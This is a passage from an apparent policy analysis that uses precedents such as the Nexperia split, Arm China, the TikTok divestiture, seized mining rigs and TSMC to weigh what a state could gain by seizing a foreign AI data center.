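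Nexperia's headquarters still had the designs, the wafer plants and the company-wide computer systems, while the Chinese managers had the packaging machines, the local staff and many of the customers. In China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), Zhang Qiuming, who runs the Chinese half, said the systems went offline and the headquarters data became inaccessible. A seized data center could be in a similar position in its first week, with intact machines but no connection to the people who had managed them.

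Nexperia's Chinese half needed most of a year to recover. By its own account in China Daily, a state newspaper, it made small batches on 12-inch wafers in March 2026, finished an independent operations system by May, and had reached mass production by August. Digitimes' *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) relays a similar claim. In September, Yicai Global more cautiously described the July and August output as "risk production", an early stage before full volume, and said that Dongguan was still recovering.

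The company's own figures also suggest a partial recovery. The Chinese half says it delivered over 40 billion chips in 11 months. Nexperia as a whole used to ship more than 110 billion a year, so Dongguan's 70% share would have been about 70 billion over 11 months. The Chinese half therefore delivered a little more than half of Dongguan's old volume, and part of that probably came from existing stock, which headquarters had expected to last several months.

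Even this recovery depended on China having its own wafer makers and on Nexperia's chips being simple. Few states have a local company that could replace Nvidia's accelerators. Delay is also more expensive for a data center. With the failure rate and falling rents assumed in the section on accelerators, the example site earns $3.9 billion over three years if it starts at once, but about $2.4 billion if it sits idle for nine months, roughly the time between the wafer cut-off and the first trial production.

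Headquarters was also rebuilding, adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Nexperia's *Company message* (2026) said in May that deliveries were already normal in many product areas. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company's one-off losses equaled more than half a year's revenue, although it earned $414 million before them. Revenue for 2025 fell by only 1%, but three of that year's four quarters came before the split.

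Nexperia and Wingtech have each won in their home courts. A Dutch court granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, and Nexperia is claiming $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, a measure that Nexperia (2026) said covered stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries and didn't affect its daily business. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million, but Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China. An AI operator that lost a site could likewise win in several countries without recovering its equipment.

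The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed may look for new investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, and calls this expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to divide Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They also say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, so much of the split has already happened.

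After talks with China about resuming exports, the Dutch minister had suspended his own order on November 19, 2025, fifty days after invoking it. China had retaliated with export restrictions that threatened to stop European car factories.

Germany met a similar problem in energy. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Germany took control of subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and that Germany and Poland took over companies linked to Gazprom, Russia's gas exporter. Germany put Gazprom Germania under a trustee in April 2022. This gave it control of storage sites and contracts, but the gas belonged to Russia. The next month Russia banned supplies to the company, and the German government had to lend it €9 billion to €10 billion, largely so it could buy gas elsewhere.

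### Arm China

Nexperia's Chinese managers had a precedent in Arm China, where a local manager defied the board for almost two years. Arm, a British company, designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold 51% of its Chinese business to investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu, and the new company, Arm China, got the right to license Arm's designs in China.

In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu, who denied wrongdoing, refused to leave. He was the company's legal representative and held its seal, which Chinese companies stamp on contracts and official filings. Without the seal, the shareholders struggled to register his replacement or take over the bank accounts.

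Arm China had few valuable machines, so its main assets were licences, contracts and several hundred engineers. A year after the board voted to remove him, Wu still controlled all of these. Most of the staff kept working, customers kept buying licences, and in August 2021 the company launched a brand for its own processor designs. Arm still had its original designs and decided which new ones Arm China would receive.

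Arm could have withheld new designs from Arm China, but a complete break would have hurt Arm badly. Arm China provided about 24% of Arm's revenue, according to Arm's 2023 share prospectus. An AI operator with one site abroad earns a much smaller share of its income there, so it would lose much less by cutting the site off.

Wu lost control of Arm China in April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative. The shareholders had the votes from the start, but they needed a local government to recognise them, so a state decided who ran the company without seizing it. Arm didn't regain control even then. It warned investors in its prospectus that it didn't control Arm China and had received some payments late.

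### TikTok's American business

In April 2024, the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the app's American business by a deadline. A new joint venture took over the business in January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Because ByteDance negotiated the terms of this forced sale, the case shows how a state separates a business into parts when the previous owner cooperates.

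The data was the easiest part to transfer because most of it had already moved. TikTok had been sending new American traffic to Oracle's cloud since 2022, and Oracle is now responsible for keeping American users' data secure there. But nobody outside ByteDance can prove that the company kept no copies of older data. Little of the equipment changed hands.

The recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, was much harder to transfer. China had placed export controls on such technology in 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to hand it over. A Chinese official described the agreed framework as a licence to use the algorithm. The joint venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

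The 2024 law barred any continuing cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm, and some members of Congress questioned whether a licence met that condition. Although the American government had the market, the courts and the servers on its side, it settled for a copy that ByteDance licenses. A host state that seized an AI model would still lack the next version.

The joint venture took responsibility for data protection, the security of the algorithm, and moderation of American content. ByteDance's side kept advertising, online shopping and the links between the American app and the rest of the world, so the new owners didn't have to rebuild the commercial business immediately. A state that seizes a data center by force can't expect the operator to keep running the parts the state finds difficult.

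### Confiscated mining machines

Bitcoin-mining machines are the closest example of computing hardware that governments have taken in bulk. Their chips repeat one calculation, and the Bitcoin network pays whoever finds a valid result, regardless of who owns the machine. A government could therefore, in principle, plug the machines in and collect the money without customers, model weights or a large staff.

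Most of the well-documented cases ended differently:

- In July 2021 police in Miri, Malaysia, crushed 1,069 machines with a steamroller after arresting people for stealing electricity to run them.
- In Iran, the head of the agency that holds state-seized property said in 2022 that it had about 150,000 pieces of mining equipment, and that courts had ordered the release of a large part of it.
- In Paraguay, the state electricity company planned in early 2026 to run some of the machines it had confiscated, with technical help from a private company, Morphware.

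These governments had mostly acted to protect their power grids. If each of the Iranian machines drew 1.5 kilowatts, running them all would have taken 225 megawatts, more than twice the example site's supply. Iran had regular power shortages, so returning or storing the machines made more sense than running them.

Mining machines also lose value in storage, because newer ones do far more calculations for the same electricity. GPUs lose value for a similar reason, though they can do many more kinds of work. The Paraguayan plan is the best comparison with an AI site because the state wanted to use the machines and looked for outside help even though the hardware was simple.

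The mining cases offer little evidence about foreign operators. Police usually took the mining machines from local people accused of stealing power or mining without a licence, and the manufacturers had no reason to interfere. An AI operator would have a reason to interfere, and its home government might too.

### What China would gain by capturing TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's accelerators, has attracted much more study than any data center. Analysts have asked for years whether China could use its plants after invading Taiwan. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese think tank, said China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

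Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that year that nobody could control the company by force because an invasion would leave the plants unable to operate. He said the plants depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. He had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but these dependencies are not in dispute.

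The most important machines come from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest patterns on chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely. Even if they were left running, the machines would need regular servicing and parts that China can't get elsewhere. China would also need engineers to run the plants. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, and that the United States and its allies offer refuge to the company's skilled workers. Since they proposed destroying the plants, McKinney and Harris evidently didn't think that dependence on foreign suppliers alone would deter China.

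China could probably get more from the older plants. TSMC first made its 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Chinese company SMIC later did the same under an executive who had worked at TSMC. Chinese engineers might therefore restart some captured lines with stockpiled parts, though with lower output. China would also gain by denying the chips to everyone else, even if it never made any itself.

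A chip plant differs from a data center in an important way. A wafer passes through about a thousand steps in sequence, and the chips are useful only if nearly all of the steps go right. If each step succeeded 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips would work, but at 99.9% only 37% would. Losing a few experienced engineers or the supply of one high-purity chemical can ruin a plant's entire output.

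Accelerators are finished products, and most can work independently of one another. A data center doesn't need a steady supply of chemicals, and when some of its GPUs fail, the rest can still run models. The TSMC studies therefore overstate how quickly captured accelerators would become useless.

The accelerators in a seized data center may lose value faster than earlier seizures suggest. A chip plant that China kept running would produce new chips every month, and even old designs stay in demand for years, but a data center can't make its own replacements. There is also no publicly known equivalent of ASML's remote shutdown for these accelerators, since Nvidia denies that its chips contain one.

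### Who held what

The table shows what happened to the four kinds of asset in the cases where they changed hands. The TikTok arrangement was less than a year old in December 2026, so its row describes the position when the deal closed.

| Case | Equipment | Designs and software | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia's Chinese plants | Local managers throughout | Headquarters at first; local managers had their own 12-inch products within a year | Headquarters cut off its records; local managers finished their own system by May 2026 | Local managers kept the plants running |
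| Arm China | Little to hold | Arm owned them; Arm China went on licensing them | Wu controlled the company's contracts and accounts for almost two years | Most stayed under Wu |
| TikTok's US business | Oracle, before and after | ByteDance kept the algorithm; the joint venture uses a copy | Joint venture, in Oracle's cloud | Divided between the joint venture and ByteDance |
| Mining machines | Police or a state agency, which then crushed, stored or returned them | Built into the machines | Nothing of value | Hardly needed |

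Physical assets mostly stayed with whoever had the support of the local authorities, regardless of what foreign courts or shareholders decided. The original owner usually kept control of the next version of the technology. In the Nexperia case, the local side eventually built a substitute, but it could draw on an entire domestic chip industry.

Most of the parties also had long-standing relationships that gave them a reason for restraint. Arm needed its Chinese revenue, and European carmakers needed Nexperia's Chinese plants. The operator of a single data center and an angry host state might have much less to lose by cutting ties completely.

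These few cases were chosen because they resemble a data center seizure in some respect, so they can't give a success rate. A more serious limit is that none of the authorities involved was trying to get the most out of what it took. The Dutch government wanted to keep technology in Europe, Malaysian police wanted to stop theft, and Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China. Russian airlines kept flying hundreds of leased Western aircraft after 2022 without the makers' support, which shows that a determined user can keep equipment working for years. A government that seized an AI data center because it badly needed the computing would probably try harder than the Dutch or the Malaysians did, but the data center's operator would also have more ways to resist than the owner of a mining rig.
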